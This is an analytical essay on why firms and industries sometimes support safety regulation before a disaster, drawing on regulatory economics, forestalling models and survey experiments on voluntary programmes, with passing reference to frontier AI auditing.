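# When industries gain by accepting safety regulation before a disaster

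## What does it mean to accept regulation early, and what would count as a gain?

A company or industry accepts regulation early when it supports a binding safety rule before a disaster of its own has forced one. For example, leaders of the American aviation industry championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made some certification mandatory, because they thought aeroplanes would not reach their commercial potential without federal action on safety. By contrast, American drug makers needed approval before selling a medicine only after a sulfanilamide preparation killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recount both histories in *Frontier AI Auditing*, where they argue that independent auditors should examine frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They want AI to reach a high standard of safety without a catastrophe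 prompting it.

A company that accepts regulation early, as the aviators did, may put itself at a disadvantage. Rules cost money now, the disaster may never happen, and a competitor that spends nothing on safety can charge less in the meantime. But an accident at one firm can hurt every firm in the business, as the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island hurt nuclear power. An early rule may therefore save the company money if it makes such an accident less likely or keeps legislators from writing something harsher afterwards. Some economists argue that companies do gain from regulation, but largely at the expense of rivals and customers. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), allowed that the state sometimes forces rules on an industry, but held that industries more usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. These views differ partly because they concern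 different strategies at different times and rest on different ideas of what counts as a gain.

### Three strategies

A company that faces a possible rule can fight it. Thomas Lyon, an economist then at Indiana University, describes an example in a 2003 article for the Cato Institute. The Clinton administration proposed energy taxes early in 1993, but opposition was so strong that it had dropped them by June. Subsidies and voluntary programmes replaced them.

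A company can instead regulate itself, following rules that it or its trade association sets and that have no legal force. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) lists several motives for voluntary restraint, including the good opinion of customers and the personal values of managers. Self-regulation is a form of forestalling when its purpose is to make a stricter law less likely. Forestalling was one of the chief aims of Responsible Care, the programme that American chemical makers set up after a gas leak killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, in 1984.

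A company can also support a binding rule. Early acceptance usually concerns a modest rule that costs little relative to the firm's revenue, such as a duty to publish a safety plan or report incidents. Unlike a voluntary code, a modest rule also binds firms that never wanted it, which is why it appeals to some executives. Some companies have supported bolder rules. In 2003 the head of the energy division at Alcoa, an aluminium maker, described his company's decision to testify for mandatory climate legislation. Alcoa had already cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 22.5 per cent below their 1990 level, and he thought it particularly important that any law give credit for past cuts.

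Voluntary restraint can discourage a law or invite one, so a company's conduct does not always show which strategy it is following. Lyon's Cato Institute article contrasts an industry that cleans up together, so that legislators see no need to act, with a single firm that cleans up alone, which invites a law by showing that its competitors could afford to do the same. DuPont acted alone in 1988 when it volunteered to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, and by 1990 governments had tightened the treaty that restricted everyone's production. Support for a binding rule can be ambiguous too, since a company may back a mild bill to block a stricter one.

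### Three moments

Timing matters as much as strategy. The aviation leaders of 1926 acted while commercial flying was still new, three decades before a crash over the Grand Canyon brought much tighter standards. American chemical makers acted after a disaster in another country, and the drug industry got its approval law after a disaster of its own.

Acceptance counts as early if the company has not yet had a disaster of its own. Bhopal was Union Carbide's disaster because the firm ran the plant, so an American competitor that supported a binding safety law afterward would still have been accepting regulation early. It can be unclear whether an event is severe enough to count as a disaster. AI developers had a series of security incidents in 2026 that were far less severe than Bhopal, and one can argue either way about whether they have already had a disaster.

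How much a firm gives up by supporting a rule depends on when it does so. Before any disaster, few voters are asking for a law, so a firm that supports one takes on a cost it could probably have avoided. After the firm's own disaster, a law is often coming anyway, so the firm may give up little by supporting it. A finding about one of these stages is therefore weak evidence about the other. Most of the measurements concern voluntary programmes, and the best-studied industry programme, Responsible Care, began after a disaster and involved no binding rule. It cannot by itself settle whether a firm should back a law before a disaster.

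### What counts as a gain, and for whom

The most basic gain is survival, with an industry keeping what a former head of the chemical makers' association called its "franchise to operate". Profit is a more ordinary measure, though it can take years to show in the accounts. Share prices respond faster. To estimate what investors think an accident or a new law will cost, researchers use event studies, which measure how far share prices depart from their expected path in the days after an event. A firm can also gain market share, even in a shrinking market, or lighter rules later. Lighter rules are the benefit most relevant to a firm deciding whether to accept a modest rule now, but they are also the hardest to observe.

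A firm can gain from accepting regulation even if its industry does not. DuPont was the world's leading producer of CFCs when it gave them up, but its patents had expired and the gases had become a commodity with thin margins. The phase-out ended a product that its competitors still depended on and moved customers to substitutes, where DuPont had a large lead. Lyon judges that the public probably gained too, because the environmental benefit was substantial.

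An industry can gain from a rule that does nothing for safety. Stigler's example was weight limits on trucks. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. A heavy load wears out a road equally in both cases, but a truck running between two stations competes with the train. Stigler then compared limits across the states and found them looser where farms had many trucks, where railway hauls were long (trucks competed poorly over distance) and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Looser limits on good roads also fit an honest public purpose, so the statistics alone don't show that the railways influenced the limits. The two-station rule is stronger evidence that they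 did, though not proof.

The railways, of course, did not have to obey the truck limits. Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, studied firms that did have to obey: American manufacturers under the workplace rules of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the pollution rules of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), from 1974 to 1978. In simplified form, they modelled an industry's profit as

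Π = α₁R + α₂(R × S) + α₃(R × U) + α₄(R × F) + other factors

Here R is the cost of complying with the rules, S the average size of a plant, U the share of workers with union coverage, and F the share of employment in the North and Midwest. Bartel and Thomas expected α₁, which measures the direct burden, to be negative, and the other three coefficients, which measure advantages over competitors, to be positive. If those advantages are large enough, a heavier regulatory burden raises profits in an industry of big, unionised plants in the North and Midwest.

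Bartel and Thomas concluded that large unionised northern firms were gaining wealth at the expense of small non-union firms in the South and West. Their estimate is rough because they inferred transfers between firms from differences between whole industries and used fines as a stand-in for the cost of OSHA's rules. They conceded that they had not tested whether the rules were worth their cost to society, though they cited studies that had found the benefits "quite limited".

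*OSHA Enforcement, Industrial Compliance and Workplace Injuries* (Bartel and Thomas, 1982) found that OSHA's enforcement reduced injuries slightly. Ten per cent more inspections went with about 0.4 per cent fewer lost workdays, an elasticity of −0.04. A rule can do good and still favour the firms already in the market. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman gives drug approval as an example, because large established companies can bear its costs far more easily than small innovators. So whether a company profits from a rule is no guide to whether the rule works.

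Researchers disagree about whether the public also gains, even when firms only regulate themselves. Lyon thinks the public is unlikely to lose when firms forestall regulation, because citizens who find the voluntary effort inadequate can still press for a law. Coglianese and Nash report the opposite worry, that voluntary programmes create an impression of progress and take the pressure off politicians. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the Review of Economic Studies, shows that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. How much the delay matters depends on the harm. Citizens unhappy with slow progress on litter can organise next year and lose little. If the harm is a single large accident, next year may be too late, so Lyon's reassurance is much weaker.

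### Two meanings of "preemption"

Writers on this subject use "preemption" in two unrelated senses. Economists and political scientists often use it to mean forestalling stricter regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ask whether modest voluntary steps by firms dissuade people from seeking strict laws. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain why this can work. Consumers find it burdensome to enter politics, so firms can deter them by offering enough restraint beforehand that a political fight isn't worth the trouble. Malhotra, writing for Stanford GSB (2019), gives the example of stock-market circuit breakers, the automatic halts in trading after a steep fall, which may keep a government from imposing a tax.

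American lawyers use "preemption" differently, to mean the doctrine under which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) traces this doctrine to the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution. It distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation contains explicit language overriding state law, from implied preemption, where it does not.

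Forestalling succeeds when legislators pass no law, whereas federal preemption requires the federal government to act and can displace state rules already in force. A company can pursue both at once by backing a mild national law that would override stricter state ones. Its gain from "accepting regulation" may then come mostly from no longer having to obey the state laws.

### The missing comparison

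Judging whether a firm gained by accepting a rule means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe.

Disasters prevented by early rules are hard to see. If the 1926 certification rules kept an unsafe aeroplane on the ground, no newspaper reported the crash they prevented. Disasters that do happen produce inquiries, books and statutes, so any list of industries and their safety laws, including the one Brundage and colleagues give, will lean towards industries where something went badly wrong. This makes regulation after disaster look more inevitable than it is.

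Voluntary programmes leave better records, but firms choose whether to join them. Coglianese and Nash's review of the research found that joiners tend to be larger, to release more toxic chemicals and to face more regulation already. This makes the programmes' effects hard to measure, as their account of the EPA's 33/50 programme shows. Launched in 1990, it asked firms to cut their releases of 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. The agency ended the programme in 1996 and declared that releases had fallen by half. Khanna and Damon, who modelled the decision to join as well as the results, attributed a cut of about 28 per cent over the first three years to participation. Vidovic and Khanna found that firms had made most of the reductions before the programme began, which suggests that they joined to get credit for work already done. Gamper-Rabindran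 found that in the chemical industry the benefit disappeared once the analysis left out two ozone-depleting chemicals, which binding rules under the Montreal Protocol were eliminating anyway. These four assessments differ largely because each rests on a different assumption about what firms would have done without the programme.

Governments rarely assign companies to voluntary programmes by lottery, so Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007), in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, used confidential census data to match factories in two federal climate programmes with similar non-participants and compare their spending on fuel and electricity. Matching can allow only for differences that the census records, so they also modelled the decision to join, to allow for unrecorded differences such as how much a factory's manager cares about energy. With either method, the programmes changed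 energy spending by no more than 10 per cent, and probably by less than 5. Participants in one of them, Climate Wise, appear to have spent 3 to 5 per cent more on electricity for two years, after which the difference disappeared.

It is even harder to know what law would have passed otherwise. When an industry restrains itself and no statute follows, forestalling may have worked, or the bill's supporters may never have had the votes. Threats of regulation and voluntary restraint also tend to occur together. The EPA had already announced plans to regulate most of the 33/50 chemicals when it invited firms to cut them voluntarily, so it is hard to separate the effect of the invitation from the effect of the threat. Malhotra and colleagues avoid this problem by testing directly, in experiments on voters, activists and government officials, how people respond to a voluntary programme. Their experiments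 measure how much people want regulation, which is not enough on its own to pass a statute.

Researchers can't run even that sort of experiment on whole industries. The United States has only one nuclear power industry, so there is no second one that avoided the Three Mile Island accident to compare it with.

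## Why might a firm want a rule that it could avoid?

Economists have modeled when a firm should gain by restraining itself or supporting a law. In some models, the firm accepts a small cost now to avoid a larger one later. In others, it wants the law itself, either because other firms' carelessness hurts it or because the law costs its competitors more than it costs the firm.

### Keeping consumers out of politics

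Maxwell and colleagues modelled forestalling as a game in three stages. Polluting firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to lobby for a law. The firms then compete to sell their products. Cutting pollution raises production costs, so consumers get a cleaner environment but pay higher prices.

Politics costs consumers time and money, because they must learn about the issue, organise and lobby against firms that are lobbying too. They go to this trouble only if they expect a law that improves enough on what the firms have volunteered. In simplified form, they enter politics if

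V(law) − V(restraint) > K

Here V(restraint) is what consumers gain from the voluntary cuts, after allowing for higher prices, V(law) is what they would gain from the law they could win, and K is the cost of winning it. Firms can keep consumers from lobbying by cutting pollution until V(law) − V(restraint) is no larger than K. The cuts can therefore fall short of the law by an amount worth K to consumers. If lobbying costs consumers little, firms must offer nearly as much as the law would require. If it costs so much that consumers would not lobby even if firms did nothing, firms have no reason to offer anything.

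Economists had long used similar models to explain how an established company keeps a new competitor out of its market. Usually the company makes entry less rewarding, for instance by building enough spare capacity to threaten a price war. In this model, firms' voluntary pollution cuts instead make a political campaign more rewarding for consumers, partly because a firm that has already paid for part of a clean-up has less to lose from a law and so less reason to fight it. Consumers still don't campaign, because the cuts improve their situation without a campaign even more than they improve the result of one.

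This is why Maxwell and colleagues conclude that both sides can end up better off. Consumers stay out of politics only if they do at least as well as they would by lobbying, and lobbying would now leave them better off than it would have if firms had done nothing. Firms volunteer only if doing so costs them less than fighting over a law and then complying with it. Part of the gain is the money both sides save on politics. The result holds under certain conditions, and it compares voluntary restraint with a costly political contest, not with a good law passed without one.

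The argument assumes that firms cannot undo their restraint once consumers have decided not to push for regulation. If they could, consumers would expect firms to relax as soon as the threat had passed, and the offer would not deter them. A factory that has replaced its equipment comes close to meeting this assumption, but a company that has published a policy does not, because it can rewrite the policy next year.

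A firm can gain from voluntary restraint even when its opponents still lobby against it. *A Rent-Seeking Model of Voluntary Overcompliance* describes a polluting firm and an environmental group that lobby against each other whether or not the firm makes a concession. If the firm makes a small concession beforehand, the group has less to win and lobbies less. Society also gains, although the firm concedes less than would be best for society.

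These models leave out delay. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) model firms, activists and a regulator interacting over time. Activists can boycott a firm or wait for a law. When the regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to keep it from stepping in, which benefits the firms and hurts the activists. When the regulator is inactive, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and the activists gain at the firms' expense. Egorov and Harstad think this fits the pattern of more activism and self-regulation in the United States and more public regulation in Europe.

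A firm that forestalls a law may gain partly from the years in which it operates under weaker restraint than the law would have imposed. But none of these models gives a firm a reason to want the law itself. A firm may also prefer to fight a bill if losing would cost it little. Lyon's Cato Institute article argues that firms have more reason to oppose a bill, and less reason to restrain themselves, when they expect the government to offer subsidies if the bill fails.

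### Why firms wait for one another

Forestalling a law usually takes a whole industry, which makes it difficult. Suppose ten firms could hold off a law if all of them cut their pollution. Each firm would pay for its own cuts, but all ten would escape the law. A firm that thinks the other nine can manage without it does best by doing nothing. So does a firm that expects the other nine to do nothing, because it would have to make the whole industry's cuts alone to satisfy consumers. A firm willingly pays its share only if it believes that the others will pay theirs and that its own share is needed to hold off the law.

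Economists call this free riding, and some thought it would prevent industries from regulating themselves at all. But *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports a result by the economists Segerson and Dawson that some firms will join a voluntary programme even though others free ride. They will join as long as membership costs them less than the law or the public pressure that would follow if the programme collapsed. Lenox presumes that the firms that join are those with the most to lose from a collapse.

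Small communities have often found ways to punish free riders. Lenox cites New England lobstermen, who cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished, and the medieval fairs in Champagne, where judges chosen by the merchants expelled traders who broke their agreements. A modern trade association can do much less. It cannot legally damage a competitor's property, antitrust rules bar its members from jointly boycotting a competitor, and a member who objects to a penalty can resign.

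Weak enforcement also gives careless firms a reason to join if membership persuades outsiders that a firm is careful (economists call this adverse selection). Once a firm has joined, it can benefit from the association's reputation while spending less on safety (moral hazard). Lenox calls such members laggards. Free riders neither join nor improve, leaders do both, and loners improve without joining. Laggards harm careful members by making membership a worse sign of quality.

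A firm cannot resign from a law as it can from a voluntary code. This is probably the simplest reason for a careful firm to prefer a law, even though a code is more flexible. The firm would pay for the safety measures either way, but under a law its competitors would pay too. The preference is strongest in a firm that already meets the proposed standard, since the law would cost it little beyond paperwork.

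Free riding does not disappear, however. Getting a law passed takes money and political favours, but every careful firm benefits from the law, whether or not it lobbied. Each would prefer that another firm do the lobbying, so a firm may sincerely want a rule and still do almost nothing to get it.

### Suffering for other firms' mistakes

A firm cares whether its competitors are careful partly because outsiders cannot easily tell the firms apart. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, explains this for groups of individuals, such as the employees of a company or the citizens of a country. A group's reputation matters only when people see its members' past behaviour imperfectly. If people saw it perfectly, they would judge each member alone, and if they could not see it at all, no member would have a reason to protect the group's good name.

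In Tirole's model, employers hire people for either a sensitive job, where cheating does a lot of damage, or a safer job that pays less. Some people never cheat, some always do, and the rest are opportunists, who weigh the immediate profit from cheating against the chance that a later employer will find out and offer them only the safer job. When most people are honest, employers trust anyone without a known offence, so opportunists stay honest to keep a clean record. But when cheating is common, employers suspect even people with clean records, so opportunists gain little from staying honest and they cheat.

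Tirole then asked what happens if a group of honest people faces a single, unusually strong temptation. Those who give in spoil their records and have less to lose by cheating again. Newcomers have clean records, but employers cannot tell that they are new and suspect them too. If the older offenders leave slowly enough, the newcomers also find honesty unprofitable, and the group stays corrupt after every original offender has gone. A brief crackdown does not reverse this, because restoring trust takes a minimum number of years without corruption. Tirole offered this asymmetry as a suggestive example, not as proof that reputations generally fall faster than they recover. The version he published in 1996 sets out the conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

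If industries behave like this, preventing the loss of a reputation is worth more than a comparison of one year's costs would suggest. But the people in Tirole's model choose to cheat, whereas an accident can happen to a firm that has taken reasonable care. His result is therefore most relevant to accidents that reveal a firm's decision, such as spending too little on maintenance, and to industries in which a bad reputation makes further spending on safety seem pointless.

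Management scholars have applied the idea to whole industries. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, credit King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) with the term "reputation commons", by analogy with a shared pasture that each herdsman is tempted to overgraze. An industry has such a commons only when the public cannot judge each firm separately, so that one firm's misbehavior hurts them all. An Amoco executive complained that after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 the public had "painted" his company "with the same brush" as Exxon. The founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up after Three Mile Island, said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

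Firms can be punished together even when nobody thinks they are all to blame. When the American government could not establish which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up. Barnett and King add that regulators sometimes prefer one policy for all firms because it is easier to run and leaves less room for corruption. Activists may also pick a target almost at random. Protesters singled out Starbucks and Nike over working conditions at their suppliers, although these were no worse than at their competitors' suppliers, and in some cases better.

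A careful firm could try to set itself apart by publishing its own record. Lenox explains that this often fails because readers can't judge one company's figures on accidents or emissions without comparable figures from the others, and because a company that publishes more gives activists more to criticise. A law requiring every firm to report the same things solves both problems, so a careful firm may want compulsory disclosure even though it would be foolish to disclose alone. Organic farmers wanted a common standard for a related reason. Their trade association campaigned for years for federal rules on what counts as organic produce, and then expected sales to grow rapidly under the official seal.

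The case for including every firm is stronger still if the public judges an industry by its worst member. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, argues that industry reputations increasingly work this way. Economists call a shared benefit that depends on the weakest contributor a "weak link" good. A flood wall is one example, since raising nine sections doesn't protect a town if the tenth is low. Nine careful companies would then gain little from being more careful and a great deal from bringing the tenth up to their standard. They could pay it to improve, teach it how, or support a law that compels it.

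A shared reputation gives firms a motive to accept regulation early, but the damage from an accident may be easier to see after one has happened. Barnett and King argue that a major crisis changes how people interpret later events, so that minor errors begin to alarm them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the kind of small lapses in airline security that had previously gone unnoticed led to calls for stricter rules. An industry that has never had such a crisis may underestimate how much its members depend on one another at the time when acting on it would be cheapest.

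### Making competitors pay more

A firm may also want a rule that protects nobody, so long as it burdens competitors. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors go out of business. A large company that does this loses money faster than its victims because it sells more. A company that raises its competitors' costs need not lose anything. Competitors cut output as soon as their costs rise, so the company can profit at once by raising its price or market share, even if none of them closes. Salop and Scheffman thought a compulsory product standard could shut competitors out while costing its backer almost nothing.

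Their model has one large firm that sets the price and many small firms that follow it. The rule pays if it raises the price by more than it raises the large firm's average cost, assuming for simplicity that the large firm keeps its output unchanged. Written out, the condition is

rise in the large firm's average cost < rise in the small firms' marginal cost ÷ [1 + e ÷ ((1 − m) × s)]

Suppose a large firm has half the market, and a 1% price rise cuts customers' purchases by 0.5% and increases small firms' output by 1%. If a safety rule raises the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, the price rises by half as much. The large firm then gains if the rule adds less than that to its own average cost. If a 1% price rise instead cuts purchases by 2%, the price rises by only one fifth as much as the small firms' marginal cost. Raising competitors' costs therefore works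 best for products that people will not readily give up.

A rule can raise profits across an industry even when it burdens every firm equally. This can happen if new firms cannot easily enter the market, customers are not very sensitive to price, and the rule raises marginal cost more than average cost. Prices then rise by more than average cost does, at consumers' expense, so established firms may welcome the rule although it raises costs for all of them.

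An American pollution rule favoured one group of coal producers over another. Eastern coal contains more sulphur than western coal, so western producers had an advantage when power stations had to reduce sulphur pollution. Lyon recounts that in the late 1970s eastern producers joined environmentalists to win a rule requiring every new coal-fired power station, whatever coal it burned, to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust gas. A power station that had to buy scrubbers anyway had much less reason to pay for cleaner coal.

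More surprisingly, a firm might want stricter rules for something it sells itself. In *For Safety or Profit?*, Perlman models when this happens and studies how companies use scientific information to get the health and safety standards they prefer. Regulators often depend on manufacturers for evidence about risk, so a company can influence a standard by choosing which evidence to supply. DuPont's lead in substitutes when it gave up CFCs suggests one motive, which is that a firm may gain from restrictions on an old product if it is ahead in developing the replacement.

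A company may also want a rule because of money it has already spent. If a government promises to credit early cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, a company that has made those cuts gains nothing from the promise unless a law makes the credits valuable. Lyon points out that such promises give companies a reason to want the law, even when the government hopes that voluntary cuts will remove the demand for one. These companies need not intend to harm their competitors, but the effect on competitors is much the same.

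### Showing that a rule is affordable

Legislators have reason to distrust a company that says a rule would be cheap, because it may want to burden its competitors, and equal reason to distrust a competitor that calls the rule ruinous. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, asked how a company could convince legislators.

His model has two firms, two periods and a government that wants the best outcome for society. Each firm can use a cheap, harmful technology or a cleaner, more expensive one. The clean technology may cost a little or a lot, and only the firms know which. Regulation benefits society only if the cost is low, and at first the government thinks this too unlikely to justify a rule. One firm is better than the other at using the clean technology, so it would gain from a rule whether the cost is low or high. Nobody believes this firm when it says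 the cost is low, because it would say so in either case.

The better firm can instead adopt the clean technology before anyone requires it. It loses profit in the first period because its competitor is still using the cheap technology. If the government takes the hint and regulates, the firm earns more in the second period, when its competitor must use the clean technology too. The firm acts early if

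first-period profit lost < d × second-period profit gained

where d is the weight it gives to the later period, which can exceed 1 if that period is longer. When the clean technology is cheap, the loss is small and the condition can hold. When the technology is expensive, the loss is larger and the gain may be too small to cover it. If only a firm facing low costs would act early, early action is convincing evidence that costs are low, and the government responds with a rule.

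In some versions of the game, adopting the clean technology is less reliable evidence of low costs, because a high-cost firm sometimes does the same in the hope that the government will mistake it for a low-cost one. Denicolò concludes that firms may go beyond what the law requires even when a stricter law would be bad for society. Lyon, who told the DuPont story as an example of signalling, warned that a government that favours its own country's producer may use good information to write a rule that mainly protects the company and does little for the environment.

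In Denicolò's model, unlike that of Maxwell and colleagues, restraint by firms leads to a law. He cites evidence that restraint often comes before stricter rules, as with the American appliance-efficiency law of 1987 and the clean-air amendments of 1990. This doesn't establish that restraint led to the rules, because the firms may have been preparing for laws they expected, or may have tried and failed to prevent them. His better evidence is that some firms going beyond the existing rules, including DuPont and the oil company Arco, openly called for stricter ones.

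The models also differ on whether restraint must last. In Maxwell and colleagues' model it must be binding, because a temporary improvement would not satisfy consumers. In Denicolò's basic model the firm only has to show what the clean technology costs, and it can go back to the cheap technology if the government does not regulate. Being able to reverse the decision makes the demonstration cheaper.

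### What accepting a rule might cost

Most of these models concern pollution that continues every year, but a firm worried about a disaster faces a small chance of a very large loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an industry has ten similar firms. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance of a disaster at one of them, and the backlash would cost every firm $40 million. A modest rule costs each firm $1 million a year. If all ten follow it, the yearly chance of disaster falls to 4 per cent, and the backlash may also be milder because the industry already has rules in place.

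| What the firms do | Yearly cost of the rule | Chance of disaster | Loss to each firm | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wait | 0 | 5% | 40 | 2.0 |
| All accept, and the loss falls to 25 | 1 | 4% | 25 | 2.0 |
| All accept, and the loss stays at 40 | 1 | 4% | 40 | 2.6 |
| All accept, and the loss falls to 15 | 1 | 4% | 15 | 1.6 |
| One firm acts alone | 1 | 4.9% | 40 | 2.96 |

The last column is the cost of the rule plus the expected loss, which is the chance of disaster multiplied by the loss if it happens. Firms break even on accepting the rule when the loss falls from 40 to 25. The lower chance of disaster saves each of them 0.4 a year (1 per cent of 40), and the milder backlash saves 0.6 (4 per cent of 15). Prevention therefore covers less than half the cost of the rule. Without a milder backlash, the rule would have to halve the chance of disaster, to 2.5 per cent,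 for firms to break even.

A firm that acts alone does much worse. It reduces the industry's risk by only a tenth as much and gets no milder backlash, so it expects to lose 2.96 a year, while each of its nine competitors expects to lose 1.96. Free riding is just as tempting when the other firms comply. Suppose nine firms follow a voluntary code, the tenth does not, and the backlash still falls to 25 for everyone. The chance of disaster is then 4.1 per cent, so the tenth firm expects to lose about 1.0 a year and each of the others about 2.0. A binding rule prevents the tenth firm from free riding.

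Averages also don't show how the decision feels to a manager. With the rule and a yearly risk of 4 per cent, there is about a two in three chance that ten years will pass without a disaster. The firm will then have spent 10 on the rule with no visible benefit, even if accepting it was the right decision. Without the rule, at a yearly risk of 5 per cent, the chance of ten years without a disaster is still about 60 per cent. A manager who expects to leave within ten years, or whose shareholders judge each year's profit separately, therefore has a reason to wait that is not included in the last column.

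The example also covers only the firms, so the loss of 40 is what a disaster costs each company and excludes harm to the people it injures. It leaves out the possibility that a firm gains customers because the rule hurts its competitors more. Such a firm could profit from accepting the rule even if doing so didn't make the backlash milder.

The example treats the yearly cost of 1 as permanent. Its most important omission is that later legislators can tighten an early rule, with or without a disaster. In Denicolò's model, the government also cannot make long-term commitments, and it regulates because a firm has shown that compliance is affordable. An industry that accepts a cheap rule may likewise show legislators that it could afford a more expensive one. If they doubled the rule's cost to 2 a year without further improving safety, accepting would cost 3.0 even with the loss reduced to 25.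 The cost of waiting could also rise above 2.0, since a legislature can impose a strict law on an industry that has supported no rule.

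## Does voluntary restraint reduce the demand for new laws?

In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, voluntary restraint discourages new laws, but in Denicolò's it can lead to them. To test whether restraint prevents new laws, Malhotra and colleagues asked people how much they wanted strict environmental laws before and after telling them what firms would do voluntarily. The experiments covered self-regulation, not industry support for a binding rule, and were not prompted by a recent disaster.

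### Asking activists, voters and officials

The researchers questioned people who might press for a law or help to make one: 2,374 affiliates of Audubon, the American bird-conservation society, 1,722 petition signers, 1,708 members of the public and two samples of government officials, of 923 and 608 people. The laws covered six environmental issues, and one would have banned all plastic packaging for food and drink.

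Respondents said how much they supported a law, then read about a voluntary programme and answered again. The programme was either broad, with every firm in the industry taking part, or narrow, with only half, and it was either deep or shallow. In the packaging example, firms in a deep programme promised containers with 70 per cent recycled content and firms in a shallow one promised 30 per cent, both far short of a ban.

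Among the Audubon affiliates, support for the strict law started at 69 out of 100.

| Voluntary programme | Fall in support | Support afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm joins, deep | 20 | 49 |
| Every firm joins, shallow | 14 | 55 |
| Half the firms join, deep | 3 | 66 |
| Half the firms join, shallow | 2 | 67 |

The number of firms that joined a voluntary programme affected support for a strict law far more than what the firms promised. Expanding a shallow programme from half the industry to all of it lowered support by a further 12 points, while deepening a programme that covered only half lowered it by one. Even among Audubon affiliates, a shallow programme reduced support for the strict law by a fifth. Modest programmes also made voters and officials less keen on strict laws, and again the effect was strongest when every firm joined.

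Some respondents may have changed their answer only because a second question seemed to invite it, but this probably explains little of the larger falls in support. Respondents who read about narrow programmes also answered twice, and their support barely moved.

The researchers also simulated the political contest over the laws. The side favouring regulation dominated in 68 per cent of cases when firms did nothing, 16 per cent when their restraint was broad but shallow, and 4 per cent when it was broad and deep (Malhotra 2019). Narrow programmes made little difference. If the two sides are close to begin with, a fairly small change in average opinion can have a large effect on the outcome. However, the simulation leaves out lobbyists, party leaders and the other items on a legislature's agenda.

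Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". An industry can get most of the political benefit of a serious programme from a weak one if every firm joins. He thinks people may care about how many firms take part because a programme that covers every firm looks like a real substitute for a law. He suggests that this makes it more important for outside bodies to audit companies and publish what they find.

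A trade association that wants every firm to join has a reason to keep its standards low, and low standards let in the careless firms most likely to cause a disaster. The association may then reduce demand for a law without making a disaster much less likely. In that case, firms would face less political pressure for now, but the backlash after an accident could be as bad as if they had done nothing.

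### When a company's example raises support for a law

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, reached a different result. They studied politically contested corporate practices, such as selling cage-free eggs or wood from sustainable forests. They tested whether a company's decision to adopt such a practice would reduce support for a law, by making people think business was handling the problem, or increase it, by alerting people to a problem that needed a law. In two studies, they found that announcing a change in corporate practice could increase support for legislation requiring it, though the effect depended on the respondent's politics. They suggested that legislators use corporate endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

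A framework in Kolcava (2022), *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, helps to show how both findings can be true. A person's demand for an additional law, R, depends on two beliefs, which in turn depend on how much firms already seem to be doing, L:

R = R(P(L), M(L))

Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary restraint reduces demand for a new law through two beliefs. When firms already do a lot, a law seems likely to do less good because less is left to achieve, and further action seems more costly because each added step costs more.

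But an announcement can also increase support for a law by changing what people believe. Someone who has never thought about caged hens may learn from a supermarket's promise that cages are a problem, which raises P. Someone who assumed that cage-free eggs were ruinously expensive may learn that a large company can afford them, which lowers M. Support increases if these effects outweigh the sense that firms have dealt with the matter. The effect on M is close to Denicolò's argument, but with voters instead of the government.

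The two teams also asked about different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice companies had just adopted. A shopper who sees one chain sell only cage-free eggs could easily conclude that the others should have to do the same. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the voluntary programme, so respondents could treat the programme as a cheaper alternative. Their respondents also included many activists, who probably already knew about the issues and had less to learn from an announcement. These explanations are plausible but untested, because the studies differed in their issues, respondents and laws all at once.

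If they are right, a firm that wants a modest rule can make it more likely by doing what the rule would require and saying so, but a firm that wants to avoid a strict rule does better to persuade its whole industry to make a weaker promise.

Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020) later found evidence in Switzerland that restraint can reduce demand for a law. Their paper, *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, concerns companies' social and environmental conduct abroad, a subject quite unlike plastic packaging.

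Opponents of an industry might hope to restore demand for new laws by exposing a weak programme. Kolcava tested whether this works in late 2019 with 2,112 Swiss adults, using promises that real industries had made. Some respondents read that supermarkets had promised to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020, almost 5 per cent of the plastic waste of Swiss households. Others read that car importers had promised more electric cars. Part of each group then read an accusation that the promises were greenwashing, meaning they made firms look greener than they were. A comparison group read only a neutral text about parliamentary procedure.

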